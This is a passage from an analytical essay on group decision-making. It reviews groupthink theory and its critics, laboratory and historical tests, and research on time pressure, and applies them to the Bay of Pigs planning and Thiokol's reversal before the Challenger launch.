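- "mindguards", members who take it upon themselves to keep unwelcome information from the group

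The symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides. It considers too few alternatives and too few of its objectives, fails to re-examine the option it prefers or the ones it has rejected, searches poorly for information, interprets what it finds selectively, and makes no contingency plans. These defects lower the chance of success, but a group suffering from groupthink can still be lucky and a careful group can still fail, so a bad outcome is only weak evidence of groupthink.

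In 1989, Janis wrote that a few symptoms were not enough to diagnose groupthink, and that an investigator should find practically all of them, along with the antecedents and the defects in decision-making.

### Conformity, obedience, polarisation and agreement

Conformity is the general tendency to go along with other people, even among strangers who have nothing to decide. Groupthink concerns cohesive groups making decisions, and Janis seems to have thought that their members mostly come to believe the shared view. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of the research, reports that Clark McCauley found exceptions among Janis's own cases in 1989. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, some people had agreed in public without being convinced.

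Obedience means following an instruction from someone in authority, and requires neither a group nor agreement. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from groupthink, because subordinates often guess what a leader wants before anyone gives an order. Paul 't Hart called this "anticipatory compliance" in his study of the Iran–Contra affair, in which officials of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran.

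In group polarisation, discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already favoured, which may be towards caution. Hearing more arguments for one side can be enough to cause this, even if nobody is silenced. Glen Whyte combined polarisation with prospect theory in 1989. In his account, if most members already prefer a gamble to a sure loss, discussion will strengthen that preference. Whyte kept Janis's pressure towards uniformity but attributed the risk-taking to the way members see the losses.

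Informed agreement can look just like groupthink from the outside, because any group that reaches a decision has to converge on something. Telling them apart requires knowing whether members raised objections, whether anyone answered them, and whether the objections could still have changed the decision. Aldag and Fuller therefore treat convergence as a fault only when it comes too early.

### Trinidad refused, Zapata approved

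The Central Intelligence Agency had been preparing to overthrow Fidel Castro since March 1960, under President Dwight Eisenhower. In January 1961, it planned to land a force of Cuban exiles near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast, and hold an area from which the force could launch further attacks (CIA, 1961). If the exiles could not hold the area, they were to withdraw into the nearby Escambray Mountains, where the planners believed 600 to 1,000 guerrillas were already fighting.

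In November 1960, the agency branch running the project had concluded that landing 1,500 to 3,000 men to secure a beach with an airstrip was unachievable unless the Defense Department took part. Four months later, the agency proposed to attempt such a landing alone with about 1,200 men.

Richard Bissell, the CIA's deputy director for plans, presented four options at the White House on 11 March 1961. The agency favoured the Trinidad plan, according to a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, a non-profit research group. Kennedy turned it down because he wanted to be able to deny American involvement, and the plan looked too much like an invasion. A CIA paper of 15 March, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume X, Cuba, 1961-1962*, records the objection as political.

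The agency redrew the plan in a few days. On 14 and 15 March the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, considered three new versions and chose Zapata, a landing at the Bay of Pigs. But they said none of the three was as feasible or as likely to succeed as Trinidad, according to the A-Mark Foundation. On 16 March Bissell and Allen Dulles, the CIA director, took three plans to Kennedy. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, praised the agency for making the landing "unspectacular and quiet, and plausibly Cuban in its essentials". Kennedy asked for changes to make Zapata look more like the work of guerrillas inside Cuba, the A-Mark Foundation reports, and planning continued on that basis. The CIA's *Inspector General's Survey of Cuban Operation* lists operational plans dated 11 March, 16 March and 12 April.

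Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser who attended the meetings, later described in a memoir the planners' reasons for hurrying. The president of Guatemala, where the exiles were training, wanted them out by the end of April. The rainy season would soon turn their camps to mud. The CIA expected Castro to receive Soviet jet fighters and pilots trained to fly them, after which the exiles would have no chance on their own. Dulles warned that if the government disbanded the force, its members would tell people what they had been doing. Only the jets would have changed the military odds. The other deadlines came from the difficulty of keeping the exiles waiting, and Kennedy could perhaps have dealt with that by moving them.

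About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200.

Kennedy rejected a plan and then approved a revised version. The new plan answered his objection by being less conspicuous, but it increased the military risk. About eighty miles of difficult country, much of it swamp, lay between the Bay of Pigs and the Escambray Mountains. The exiles had discussed in classes how to continue as guerrillas after a defeat, but for security reasons the classes had not covered the Zapata area. A revision can therefore answer the stated objection and still make a plan more dangerous, especially if reviewers look mainly at that objection.

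### Janis's reading and Kramer's

Janis found most of the steps in his account of groupthink in the meetings before the Bay of Pigs invasion. He thought that Kennedy's advisers were elated by the new president's successes and believed that nothing could stop them. Schlesinger opposed the invasion in memoranda to Kennedy but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside and told him not to press his doubts because the president had made up his mind. Janis cited Schlesinger as an example of self-censorship and Robert Kennedy as one of a mindguard. He also thought that the president had let the CIA's representatives dominate the discussion.

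Roderick Kramer of Stanford University re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and further memoirs that had since become available. He found that much of the new evidence did not support Janis's account. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) summarises his argument that other motives, such as the wish to keep political power, may produce groupthink in government. Kennedy had such motives. He had attacked the Eisenhower administration over Cuba during his election campaign, so cancelling a plan he had inherited from it would have been embarrassing.

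The events of March fit Kramer's account fairly well. Kennedy objected to Trinidad on political grounds, and the CIA redesigned the landing to meet his objection. The Joint Chiefs also recorded their preference for Trinidad, which would be surprising if members of the group were censoring themselves. But Kramer's account does less to explain why the Chiefs' reservation had so little influence afterwards, or why Schlesinger made his arguments in writing but kept quiet in meetings.

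*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes another explanation, that Kennedy's advisers and Richard Nixon's both developed a "runaway norm", a shared standard that kept escalating. This sounds closer to polarisation than to a wish for harmony. Colonel Jack Hawkins, who headed the CIA's paramilitary staff for the project, wrote *Paramilitary Action Against the Castro Government of Cuba* less than three weeks after the landing. It has a section on the policy restrictions that limited the effectiveness of such operations. Hawkins had helped plan the invasion, so he had an obvious interest in finding the fault elsewhere.

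### Tests on historical decisions

McCauley compared six decisions that he counted as groupthink with two that he did not. All eight groups were cohesive and under external threat, so neither condition could explain why some decided badly. According to Aldag and Fuller, he found the six remaining antecedents 21 times out of a possible 36 in the groupthink decisions, and 5 out of 12 in the others. Without the Watergate cover-up, where he found all six, the groupthink count is 15 out of 30.

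In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten decisions by sorting standard descriptions, and mostly agreed with Janis about which ones showed groupthink. Structural faults, such as poor procedures and biased leadership, were strongly linked to seeking agreement, but cohesion and a provocative situation were only weakly linked. Time pressure did not predict groupthink in either study, although other researchers have since revised the model to give it a larger role.

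Janis and two colleagues scored 19 international crises and found that decisions with more defects tended to have worse results for the United States. This supports the claim that defects lead to worse results, but it does not show whether groupthink caused the defects.

All this work is vulnerable to hindsight, because historians and participants usually know how a decision turned out when they describe it. In a 1986 experiment, people who were told that a group had performed poorly were more likely to report faults in its discussion, such as an unwillingness to listen. Accounts of a famous disaster may therefore contain more symptoms of groupthink than the meetings did.

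Researchers would benefit from studying more groups that met Janis's conditions for groupthink but decided well. The jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean may be one such group. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead found that the jury had most of the antecedents of groupthink but none of the symptoms, and they credited its methodical procedures.

### Laboratory tests

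Esser's review covers eleven laboratory studies. In the earliest, from 1977, Matie Flowers gave small groups a set of problems at a school. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, and she trained their leaders either to push their own solution or to invite discussion. Groups whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the facts, but whether the members were friends made no difference.

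Later studies followed much the same pattern. Carrie Leana had groups of students decide which employees a company should lay off, and found that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions. But members who had not worked together before withheld more information than those who had, the opposite of what Janis predicted. John Courtright came closer to confirming the theory. He told some cohesive groups to cooperate and reminded them that time was short. These groups voiced the least disagreement, but their solutions were no worse than those of the other groups.

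Laboratory studies gave little support to cohesion, the one condition that Janis considered necessary for groupthink. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though cohesion may do harm in large groups held together by personal liking. The evidence for directive leadership is stronger, but Aldag and Fuller point out that the result is partly circular, because a group whose leader promotes one solution and discourages exploration of the others will, almost by definition, consider fewer alternatives.

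In 1992 Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, finally produced the poor decisions that Janis had predicted. They put 180 students into groups of three and gave them a problem about a slow worker on an assembly line. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name and had them list what the members had in common, while the other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they told some groups that they were being filmed, and that recordings of badly functioning groups would be shown in training courses. Raters then scored the solutions from 1 to 7:

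| | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

Groups with only cohesion or only threat found better solutions, but groups with both did poorly. This is the clearest experimental support for groupthink theory, although the main model does not predict that groups with neither would do just as badly, as they did.

The symptoms that, in the theory, link cohesion and threat to poor decisions were largely missing. Members of cohesive groups reported less self-censorship, and members of threatened groups were, if anything, less annoyed by dissent. Groups that were both cohesive and threatened made the poor decisions but did not report the most symptoms. As Turner and colleagues had suggested beforehand, people affected by groupthink may not notice it. This is plausible, but if it is true, questionnaires are a poor way to test the theory.

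Turner and colleagues suspected that threatened groups were trying to protect their image. In another experiment, with 123 students in cohesive groups, the groups under threat scored 2.17 and those under no threat scored 3.66. A third set of groups faced the same threat while listening to music that the experimenters said would probably hurt their performance, and they scored 3.68. The music had not affected performance in earlier tests, so having an excuse seems to have helped by making failure less embarrassing.

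Marceline Kroon and colleagues had earlier reported an apparently conflicting result from a simulated prison riot, in which groups that would have to account for their decisions found it harder to agree and chose less risky options. Having to explain a decision may encourage care, while fear of humiliation makes people defensive. A manager accountable for a release date could easily feel both the need to explain and the fear of humiliation.

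### What the reviews concluded

In a 1990 review, W. Park found that most studies supported only part of groupthink theory, and that each had tested only some of its antecedents and consequences. Esser reached a similar view in 1998, finding little support for cohesion as an antecedent but better support for directive leadership and poor procedures. He thought it was too early to accept or reject the theory as a whole.

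He also found that researchers could not measure the eight symptoms reliably. One commercial questionnaire had five questions for each symptom. Its reliability for single symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 0 means that the answers are unrelated and 1 that they agree perfectly. The symptoms may not be distinct, or the questions may measure them poorly.

Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years, even though the term was in a Webster's dictionary by 1975, two years before Flowers published her experiment. They distinguish three readings of the theory. Under the strict reading, groupthink occurs only when all the antecedents are present. Under the additive reading, it gets worse with each one. No published study supports either. The evidence better fits the liberal reading, in which the effects depend on the particular combination of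 conditions. But this reading is the hardest to refute because it makes few predictions.

### Broader models of group decisions

Aldag and Fuller proposed replacing Janis's chain with a general model of group problem-solving. They objected that the theory was based on a few disasters, and that its vocabulary of "symptoms" and "victims" assumed a bad process from the start. A researcher who studies only fiascos cannot know whether successful groups behaved the same way, and so cannot learn what causes fiascos.

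Their model uses neutral terms, so a "lack of leader impartiality" becomes "leader impartiality", which can be high or low, and "too few alternatives" becomes the number of alternatives. It adds conditions that Janis left out, including the leader's power, the rule by which the group decides, what members discussed before the meeting, and whether they will have to work together again. It also allows for political motives, since a member who keeps quiet may be deferring to the group, returning a favour or protecting a career. The model covers the quality of a decision, whether people accept it, and whether someone later overturns it.

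Aldag and Fuller's model is a better checklist than Janis's for studying a real decision, because it does not assume that the members all wanted the same thing. It is much weaker as an explanation. Aldag and Fuller acknowledge that it is mainly descriptive and offers little guidance on which of its many elements matter most. It is also difficult to think of a group decision that would contradict it, whereas evidence could disprove Janis's claim about cohesion.

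In 2005, the social psychologist Robert Baron accepted that suppressed dissent, self-censorship and false consensus are real, but argued that they are common in ordinary groups and do not require cohesion, threat or a directive leader. In his view, it is usually enough that members identify with the group in some way, that a shared norm is emerging, and that members lack confidence in their own judgement on the matter. This would explain why researchers found the symptoms so easily in case studies and why manipulating cohesion in the laboratory had so little effect. It would also mean that finding the symptoms before a disaster does little to explain it, because most meetings would have them.

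### The groupthink reading of Challenger

In 1989, Esser and J. L. Lindoerfer applied the theory to the Challenger accident, finding 88 statements relevant to groupthink in the Rogers Commission's report. Twice as many supported its presence as its absence, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. Aldag and Fuller were not persuaded by the rise, because groups normally converge as they approach a decision. Esser and Lindoerfer had conceded that many of the defects they identified might fit any theory of poor decision-making, and their study had no comparison group.

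Two later studies relied mainly on the same report. Moorhead, Richard Ference and Neck published one in 1991, and Esser published the other in 1995. All three concluded that groupthink had played a part, but they disagreed about the evidence:

| Element | 1989 | 1991 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Little evidence | Present | Present |
| Biased leadership | Little evidence | Present | Present |
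| Illusion of invulnerability | Present | Present | Not found |
| Belief in the group's morality | Inconclusive | Present | Not found |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | Inconclusive | Present | Not found |

If researchers can find different symptoms in the same document and still make the same diagnosis, the diagnosis depends little on the symptoms. Checking each link separately against the testimony is more useful.

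| Link | Testimony that supports it | Testimony that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Little that is direct | The call joined 34 people at three sites, from a contractor and its customer |
| Structural faults | Jerald Mason called for a management decision; NASA's more senior launch officials took no part | The group mixed engineers and managers; NASA had a formal system of review |
| Provocative situation | The participants were short of time and Thiokol's customer was displeased | Better weather was about two days away |
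| Symptoms | Mason put pressure on Robert Lund; nobody on the line answered when Stanley Reinartz asked for objections; Reinartz kept the matter from Arnold Aldrich | Roger Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson and Allan McDonald objected openly |
| Defects | The managers relied on tests of damaged rings, which did not answer the fear that a cold ring would seal too late | The participants discussed the danger for hours, and McDonald proposed an afternoon launch |
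| Lower chance of success | The seal failed and seven people died | One accident cannot show how much the discussion changed the odds |

The evidence is strongest for some of the structural faults and for pressure on people who disagreed, and weakest for cohesion and for self-censorship during the main discussion. Thiokol's managers knew their engineers disagreed and overruled them.

The engineers' silence mattered at the end, when Reinartz asked for objections and none of them spoke. NASA could take this for agreement, but Thiokol's managers had just heard the engineers object and could hardly have believed that everyone agreed. The false appearance of unanimity arose between the two organisations, because Thiokol had argued off the line and returned with a single position. Companies normally settle disagreements privately before answering a customer, however well or badly their members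 get on.

The relationship between NASA and Thiokol also looks more like bargaining than a group protecting its harmony. George Hardy's statement that he would not launch over the contractor's objection meant that Thiokol could stop the flight but would be responsible for the delay. If Thiokol gave way to accommodate a major customer, as the Rogers Commission concluded, it could have done so without anyone there changing their mind about the risk. Janis's theory explains little in that case, whereas Aldag and Fuller's model, which includes competing interests and powerful participants, fits it easily.

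A defender of Janis could reply that the relevant group was smaller. The strongest candidate for groupthink that night is the final review among Thiokol's four managers, in which Lund gave up his earlier position. But the commission had only the participants' accounts of that conversation. If Lund privately still thought the launch unsafe, he was complying with a superior. If he had come to believe it was safe, Janis's explanation is more plausible, although the argument about damaged rings could also explain his change of mind.

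The theory's prediction also depends on which group is studied. Thiokol as a whole had agreed early in the evening to wait, so a desire for unanimity should have led it to maintain its refusal. If the group is instead NASA and Thiokol's managers together, the refusal created the disagreement, and withdrawing it restored unanimity. Researchers who use groupthink to explain a reversal therefore have to identify the group, and what its leader wanted, from evidence that predates the final decision.

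Escalation of commitment favours going ahead, whereas groupthink favours whichever option the group's leader prefers. A cohesive group whose leader wanted to cancel a launch would be expected to cancel it as uncritically as it would otherwise approve it, and to ignore evidence that the launch was safe. If decisions to refuse a launch prove easier to reverse than decisions to approve one, even where leaders openly prefer caution, groupthink cannot be the main reason.

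## What a deadline does to judgement

Thiokol's engineers had less than an hour to prepare their charts, and its managers reversed their recommendation in half an hour. Deadline pressure is too broad an explanation, because the phrase covers four conditions that need different remedies.

When people have too little time for the work, the remedy is more time. Nobody involved can move a fixed date, such as the date of an eclipse, but it causes no hurry if people start early enough. Missing a date can be expensive even if somebody could move it and has weeks left to decide. Tired people may judge badly however much time they have, and a three-hour extension late at night makes them more tired. An appendix to the Rogers Commission's report noted that some key managers had slept for less than two hours the night before the teleconference.

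High stakes do not by themselves make people hurry. Reb (2008), in *Regret Aversion and Decision Process Quality*, ran five experiments that prompted some participants to think about regretting their choice. In one, 49 students chose among four gambles, some expecting to learn only the result of the gamble they chose and others expecting to learn the results of the rejected gambles too. In all five experiments, people prompted to think about regret took longer to decide, and in three they also gathered more information. These participants only had to worry about choosing badly, but a manager with a launch date may also worry about being late. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers had reason to slow down for fear of an accident, but also to press on for fear of a delay.

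### Need for closure

Need for closure is the wish for a definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes it as partly a stable difference between people and partly a state that situations such as time pressure can bring on.

The need for closure works in two steps, which Kruglanski and Webster call "seizing" and "freezing". People first want an answer quickly, so they adopt whichever one the early evidence suggests. They then want to keep it, so they stop considering others. The same fact can therefore have a large effect at the start of a meeting and a very small one near the end.

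Anyone who disagrees after that point brings the uncertainty back. Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster tested how groups react to such dissent in a field experiment, published in 1991, with scout groups in Tel Aviv choosing where to hold a work camp. One member, secretly working with the experimenters, argued for or against the popular choice at different points before the deadline. The other scouts thought worse of the dissenter when the objection came close to the deadline. The experiment measured how the scouts rated this member, so it does not show that listening would have led to a better choice.

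Need for closure, the wish for any definite answer, does not fit the Challenger decision neatly. Thiokol already had a definite answer when it advised against launching below 53 °F, and a need for closure should have led its managers to keep to it. A supporter of the theory could reply that this advice had not settled the matter, because NASA disputed it and waiting for warmer weather would have left the question open for two more days. Approving the launch ended the discussion that night. On this reading, people who need closure favour whichever option ends the argument, which in a go/no-go decision is usually going ahead. This is plausible, but nobody measured the managers' need for closure, and they may simply have wanted one particular answer.

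### Groups whose members hold different facts

The people on the teleconference did not all know the same things. Boisjoly knew how dark the soot was on each flight, and McDonald knew that technicians had repaired the putty in the test motors. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile. Each member of a group receives different evidence, and the facts that everyone has favour the worse option, so the group can discover the better one only by pooling what its members know separately.

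Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed in 1992 that time pressure narrows a group's attention to whatever seems most central to finishing the task. According to this attentional focus model, some pressure helps by cutting out distractions, but too much makes the group overlook things it needs. In their experiment, groups performed best with a moderate amount of time, and the less time they had, the less they talked about anything other than the task.

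In 1999 Kelly and Karau studied groups whose members started with a preference. Groups of three chose which of two cholesterol drugs a company should sell, either as quickly as possible or with as much time as they needed. Bowman (2002) reports in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* that the effect of time pressure depended on members' initial preferences. It helped groups that already leaned towards the better drug and harmed those that leaned mildly towards the worse one. Groups that leaned strongly towards the worse drug seemed to do better under time pressure, but this result was not statistically significant.

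That last result is doubtful for other reasons. The hurried groups had to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made them more careful, and none of the groups felt much time pressure. In his doctoral dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, Karau found nearly the opposite with a similar task. Time pressure worsened decisions, but only when members began with a strong preference for the wrong drug.

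Bowman tried to settle the matter with 354 students in 118 groups of three. When 49 other students read all the facts, 82% preferred drug B. Bowman then divided the facts so that each group member saw mostly good things about drug A, and 87% of them preferred A before the discussion. To create time pressure, Bowman told some groups that only the fastest correct groups would enter a draw for $60. The others could enter by being correct and heard that there was no need to rush. These are the shares of groups that chose drug B:

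| Information during the discussion | Low time pressure | High time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 20% of 15 groups | 19% of 16 groups |
| Fact sheets | 45% of 29 groups | 23% of 30 groups |
| Fact sheets marking what only that member knew | 71% of 14 groups | 43% of 14 groups |

Altogether, 26 of 58 unhurried groups found the better drug, compared with 16 of 60 hurried ones. The unhurried groups talked for almost twelve minutes on average and the hurried ones for less than four. Members of hurried groups also said they had concentrated more on facts everyone already knew. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), which describes an experiment with the same design, reports that groups with fact sheets favoured the unshared facts in discussion, and did so more strongly when they were unhurried.

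The table suggests one reason why the earlier results conflict. The groups in Kelly and Karau's 1999 study worked from memory, while those in Karau's dissertation kept their fact sheets. Extra time may not help people much if they cannot remember the facts they need. Bowman's experiment does not establish this, though, because the effect of time pressure did not differ reliably across the three rows.

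Hurried groups whose sheets marked the unshared facts did roughly as well as unhurried groups with plain sheets. This is encouraging for organisations that cannot get more time, but they would first have to find out which facts only one person knows.

Bowman's groups had no deadline, only a reward for speed, and could have talked for an hour by giving up their chance of a prize. They were also not very anxious. On a nine-point scale of stress and similar feelings, the hurried groups averaged about 3 and the others 2.3. The experiment is good evidence that groups in a hurry share less of what they know, but it cannot show what happens when lives or jobs are at stake.

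Bowman also identifies a weakness in the attentional focus model. If time pressure improves a group's decision, the model implies that members attended to the useful facts, and if it makes the decision worse, that they attended to the wrong ones. The model needs a way to predict which facts will attract attention. Karau and Kelly (2004), in *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, consider how the type of task, the group's structure and its members' personalities might change the effect of time pressure. These refinements are reasonable, but they also give the model more ways to explain any result.

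### When hurry does little harm

Groups usually work faster but less well under time pressure. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of the research, distinguishes the quality of a group's work from how much it achieves for the time spent. A company choosing a meeting room may sensibly accept a slightly worse one to save an hour, but in a launch decision, saving an hour matters far less than avoiding an accident.

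But time pressure does not always impair judgement. Bowman cites a study in which product development teams under time pressure did not make worse products, and another in which mock juries reached their verdicts in much the same way under different time limits. Longer discussion does not guarantee a better decision either. In one comparison, groups that sat during meetings talked for longer than groups that stood, but their decisions were no better.

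Leadership may matter in longer projects. *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion* (Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2015) studied 111 project teams, comparing those whose leaders did a lot to manage the team's time with those whose leaders did little. It found that the relationship between time pressure and performance was not linear. These teams had time to reorganise their work, unlike a group on a half-hour break in a conference call.

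*Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (Kearney, 2022) reports an experiment with 142 four-person teams, in which time pressure harmed mixed-gender teams more than single-gender teams. Members of mixed teams withdrew from the work more as the pressure rose, so their teams gained less from sharing and discussing information. If teams of mixed professions react similarly, time pressure would do the most damage to meetings between different specialists, but the experiment did not test this.

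Skilled people can often decide well quickly. In a 1988 study of chess by Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall, masters' moves were nearly as good in fast games as in slow ones, while weaker players' moves became clearly worse. A master recognises positions from thousands of earlier games and has learned how similar ones turned out. The engineers and managers discussing Challenger were experienced, but no shuttle had flown with O-rings near 29 °F, so they had no comparable flight to recognise. The chess result therefore gives little reason to think they could decide well without time to analyse.

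### Threat rigidity

Most of these experiments involve small groups. In 1981 Barry Staw, who had run the best-known escalation experiment, proposed with Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton that individuals, groups and whole organisations respond to threats in similar ways. According to their theory of threat rigidity, an organisation under threat takes in less information, concentrates control in fewer hands and relies on what it already knows how to do. This can work well if the threat is familiar, but it is dangerous if the threat is new and the usual response does not fit.

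Bowman cites some support for both parts. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested groups in a business game in 1985 and found that time pressure restricted how members processed information. In other experiments, time pressure made members defer more to the group's leader and led some to speak much more than others. These findings concern small groups, so they apply to organisations only by analogy.

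Thiokol's caucus appears to fit the theory, because the managers ended it by deciding without the engineers, and preparing to launch was what everyone involved had practised most. But the managers would have had the final say without the pressure too, so the engineers' exclusion may have reflected ordinary hierarchy. Attributing it to threat would require evidence that Thiokol normally gave its engineers more influence than they had that night.

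The theory also does not clearly predict which threat an organisation will respond to. Thiokol faced both a possible accident and an unhappy customer. If the possible accident was the main threat managers felt, the familiar response might have been to keep to temperatures at which the seals had already flown. The theory can explain the approval only if the customer's displeasure worried them more.

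### Time pressure in the revised groupthink models

Moorhead, Ference and Neck gave time pressure a larger role in groupthink theory in 1991, after studying the Challenger decision. As Esser describes their model, time pressure and the leader's style are moderators, which change how strongly a group's characteristics lead to the symptoms of groupthink. For example, a cohesive group might discuss a plan freely with a week to decide and a leader who asks for objections, but suppress disagreement with only an hour and a leader who has already announced a preference.

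Neck and Moorhead revised the groupthink model again in 1995 and added methodical procedures, such as requiring a group to work through alternatives and their risks before deciding. In this version, such procedures can protect a group even when its leader is directive and time is short.

McCauley and, separately, Tetlock and colleagues compared historical decisions and found that time pressure did not predict groupthink. They tested whether time pressure has an effect of its own, whereas the revised models predict that it matters in combination with other conditions. Their findings therefore do not refute the revised models, but they do not support them either, because eight or ten decisions are too few to test combinations.

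McCauley divided the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 into two decisions by President Kennedy's advisers. They first agreed quickly that the United States needed a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink. They then considered carefully what form the response should take and settled on a naval blockade, a choice Janis had used as a model of good decision-making. The danger was much the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference on its own.

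The evidence that procedures protect a group is mixed. Neck and Moorhead credited the DeLorean jury's methodical procedure with preventing groupthink, but the jury also had no leader pushing a favoured verdict, so either could explain the result. In a 1984 experiment, Michael Callaway and Esser found that highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures made worse decisions, but only after regrouping the results by how cohesive members said they felt. In a 1985 experiment, groups with procedures took longer and made no better decisions.

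*A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups* tested procedure and time pressure together, which is closer to what the revised model requires. Groups of three worked under no, low or high time pressure, and structured groups did not perform reliably better than unstructured ones. Both kinds of group did worse than the best of several people working alone. Bowman also cites a 1997 study in which time pressure led teams to disregard their standard procedures and make worse decisions. An organisation may therefore lose the protection of a procedure just when it needs it, unless somebody is responsible for enforcing the procedure.

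### Time pressure and escalation of commitment

The link between deadlines and escalation of commitment is mostly inferred. The best-known escalation experiments varied who had made the first decision, how much money had been spent or how the project was doing, but not how long people had to decide. The sunk-cost studies that looked at time varied the delay between investments instead. *An Investigation of the Relationships between Goals and Software Project Escalation* (Lee, 2013) argues that researchers had neglected the role of goals in escalation. A launch date is a kind of goal, but people can have a goal without being short of time.

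Time pressure might increase escalation or reduce it. People with little time may stick with the existing plan because it is ready and comparing it with alternatives takes work. Or they may look at the project's prospects and never think about what the company has already spent.

Arkes and Blumer's airline question could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could give people either thirty seconds or ten minutes to decide whether to fund the last part of the plane, and tell only some of them that the airline had already spent $9 million. If time pressure made people more willing to continue only when the money was already spent, it would be strengthening the sunk cost effect. If it increased their willingness to fund a new project just as much, they would just be more inclined to say yes when rushed.

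### Fixed and chosen deadlines before Challenger's launch

Several different time limits shaped the Challenger decision, and most of them came from the people involved:

| Limit | Origin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at 9:38 a.m. | NASA chose it the previous afternoon | Challenger launched two hours later |
| Teleconference at 8:15 p.m. | The participants arranged it that evening | It began half an hour late |
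| A five-minute break | Thiokol asked for it | It lasted about half an hour |
| The cold | Nature | Warmer weather was about two days away |
| Conditions at an emergency landing site | Nature, together with NASA's safety requirements | NASA had ruled out a late-afternoon launch because of them |

The landing site, the closest thing to a fixed limit, was an obstacle to McDonald's proposal to wait for the warmest part of the day, but it did not prevent a postponement to Thursday. The limits people had chosen all moved at least a little.

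A chosen deadline can still leave people short of time, as it did the engineers who made the charts. Choosing one is often sensible, because people may otherwise put off an unpleasant decision indefinitely. But it is a mistake to treat a chosen deadline as fixed after learning something that makes more time valuable. Hensley and Griffin studied a disputed decision by Kent State University's trustees to build a gymnasium annex where students had been shot in 1970. They proposed that Janis's list of defects should also include failing to extend the time for deciding. To apply this to Challenger, we need to ask what would have been lost by taking more time.

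A two-day delay would have had drawbacks, but Mulloy's recorded objection was mainly to the standing 53-degree rule. Thiokol's recommendation raised the questions of whether to fly the next morning and whether ever to fly in such cold. Only the first needed an answer that night, and a short postponement would have left time to work on the second. The launch had already been postponed that day, so the people on the call knew the date could move. They disagreed about whether the cold was a good enough reason to move it.

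## Other explanations, and how to tell a mistaken reversal from a justified one

People who blame bias for Thiokol's reversal usually argue along these lines:

1. Thiokol refused the launch and then approved it.
2. No new evidence justified the change.
3. Pressure from NASA and the schedule produced it.
4. The approval was therefore a product of bias.

The testimony supports this argument only in part, and it also fits several explanations that do not involve bias.

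### The argument applied to Challenger

When Thiokol changed its position, perhaps only Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, changed his mind. The engineers still opposed the launch, and according to Roger Boisjoly, Jerald Mason wanted to fly throughout the caucus. Joe Kilminster had refused to recommend a launch because engineering was against it. Once Lund gave way, Kilminster could approve the launch without revising any opinion of his own about the seals. The main question is therefore why Lund gave way.

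The claim about evidence is false if it means that nothing new came up. The caucus had brought up the tests of cut O-rings, and Lund told Rogers Commission investigators that Lawrence Mulloy had raised points about the joint that Thiokol had not considered. People can also be right to change their minds without new facts, if they notice a flaw in their reasoning. The argument therefore holds only if none of the new points was good enough to justify the reversal.

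The cut-ring tests did not address the engineers' fear that a cold ring would be too slow to seal. Thiokol had tested this in early 1985 by squeezing O-rings between metal plates and then moving the plates apart roughly as a real joint would open. The Rogers Commission reports that at 100 °F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when Thiokol ended the test. These tests were also flawed, because there was no gas pressure to push the ring into place. But they were directly relevant to the engineers' fear, and the results did not support launching with the rings at 29 °F.

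Thiokol asked for its break soon after NASA objected, which suggests that pressure mattered. But NASA's objections included technical arguments as well as displeasure. Lund said that hearing George Hardy was appalled made him wonder what he had missed. He may have given in to a customer, or he may have treated an experienced colleague's disagreement as evidence, which is often reasonable. Mason thought that NASA's remarks had probably affected the lower-level engineers more than the managers, but only the engineers held their position.

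Even if the first three claims were true, they would not prove bias, because pressure sometimes pushes people towards the right answer. A manager who thought the launch was dangerous but approved it to please a customer would have judged the risk correctly and then disregarded it, which is worse than bias.

### A shifted burden of proof

Suppose Lund thought, both before and after the break, that the seals had a 10% chance of failing. He would refuse to launch if Thiokol had to show that the launch was safe, because 10% is far too high, but he would approve if it had to show that the launch would fail, because 10% is far too low.

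This would explain how Thiokol could reverse itself in half an hour on so little evidence. It also matches Lund's testimony that the roles had switched that night and that he didn't notice until days later. After the accident, Lund had reason to prefer the explanation that he had slipped into the wrong way of thinking. But Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that the meeting had felt that way to him too, and that a colleague had summed it up in much the same words.

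NASA's managers may not have thought they were shifting the burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready to fly. But Kilminster had already certified this motor on 9 January, and Mulloy pointed out that NASA had flown 24 times with no temperature limit for the joint. People who propose a new rule usually have to justify it. Both conventions are sensible, but they conflict when a contractor discovers a danger after certifying its hardware, and nobody on the call settled which one applied.

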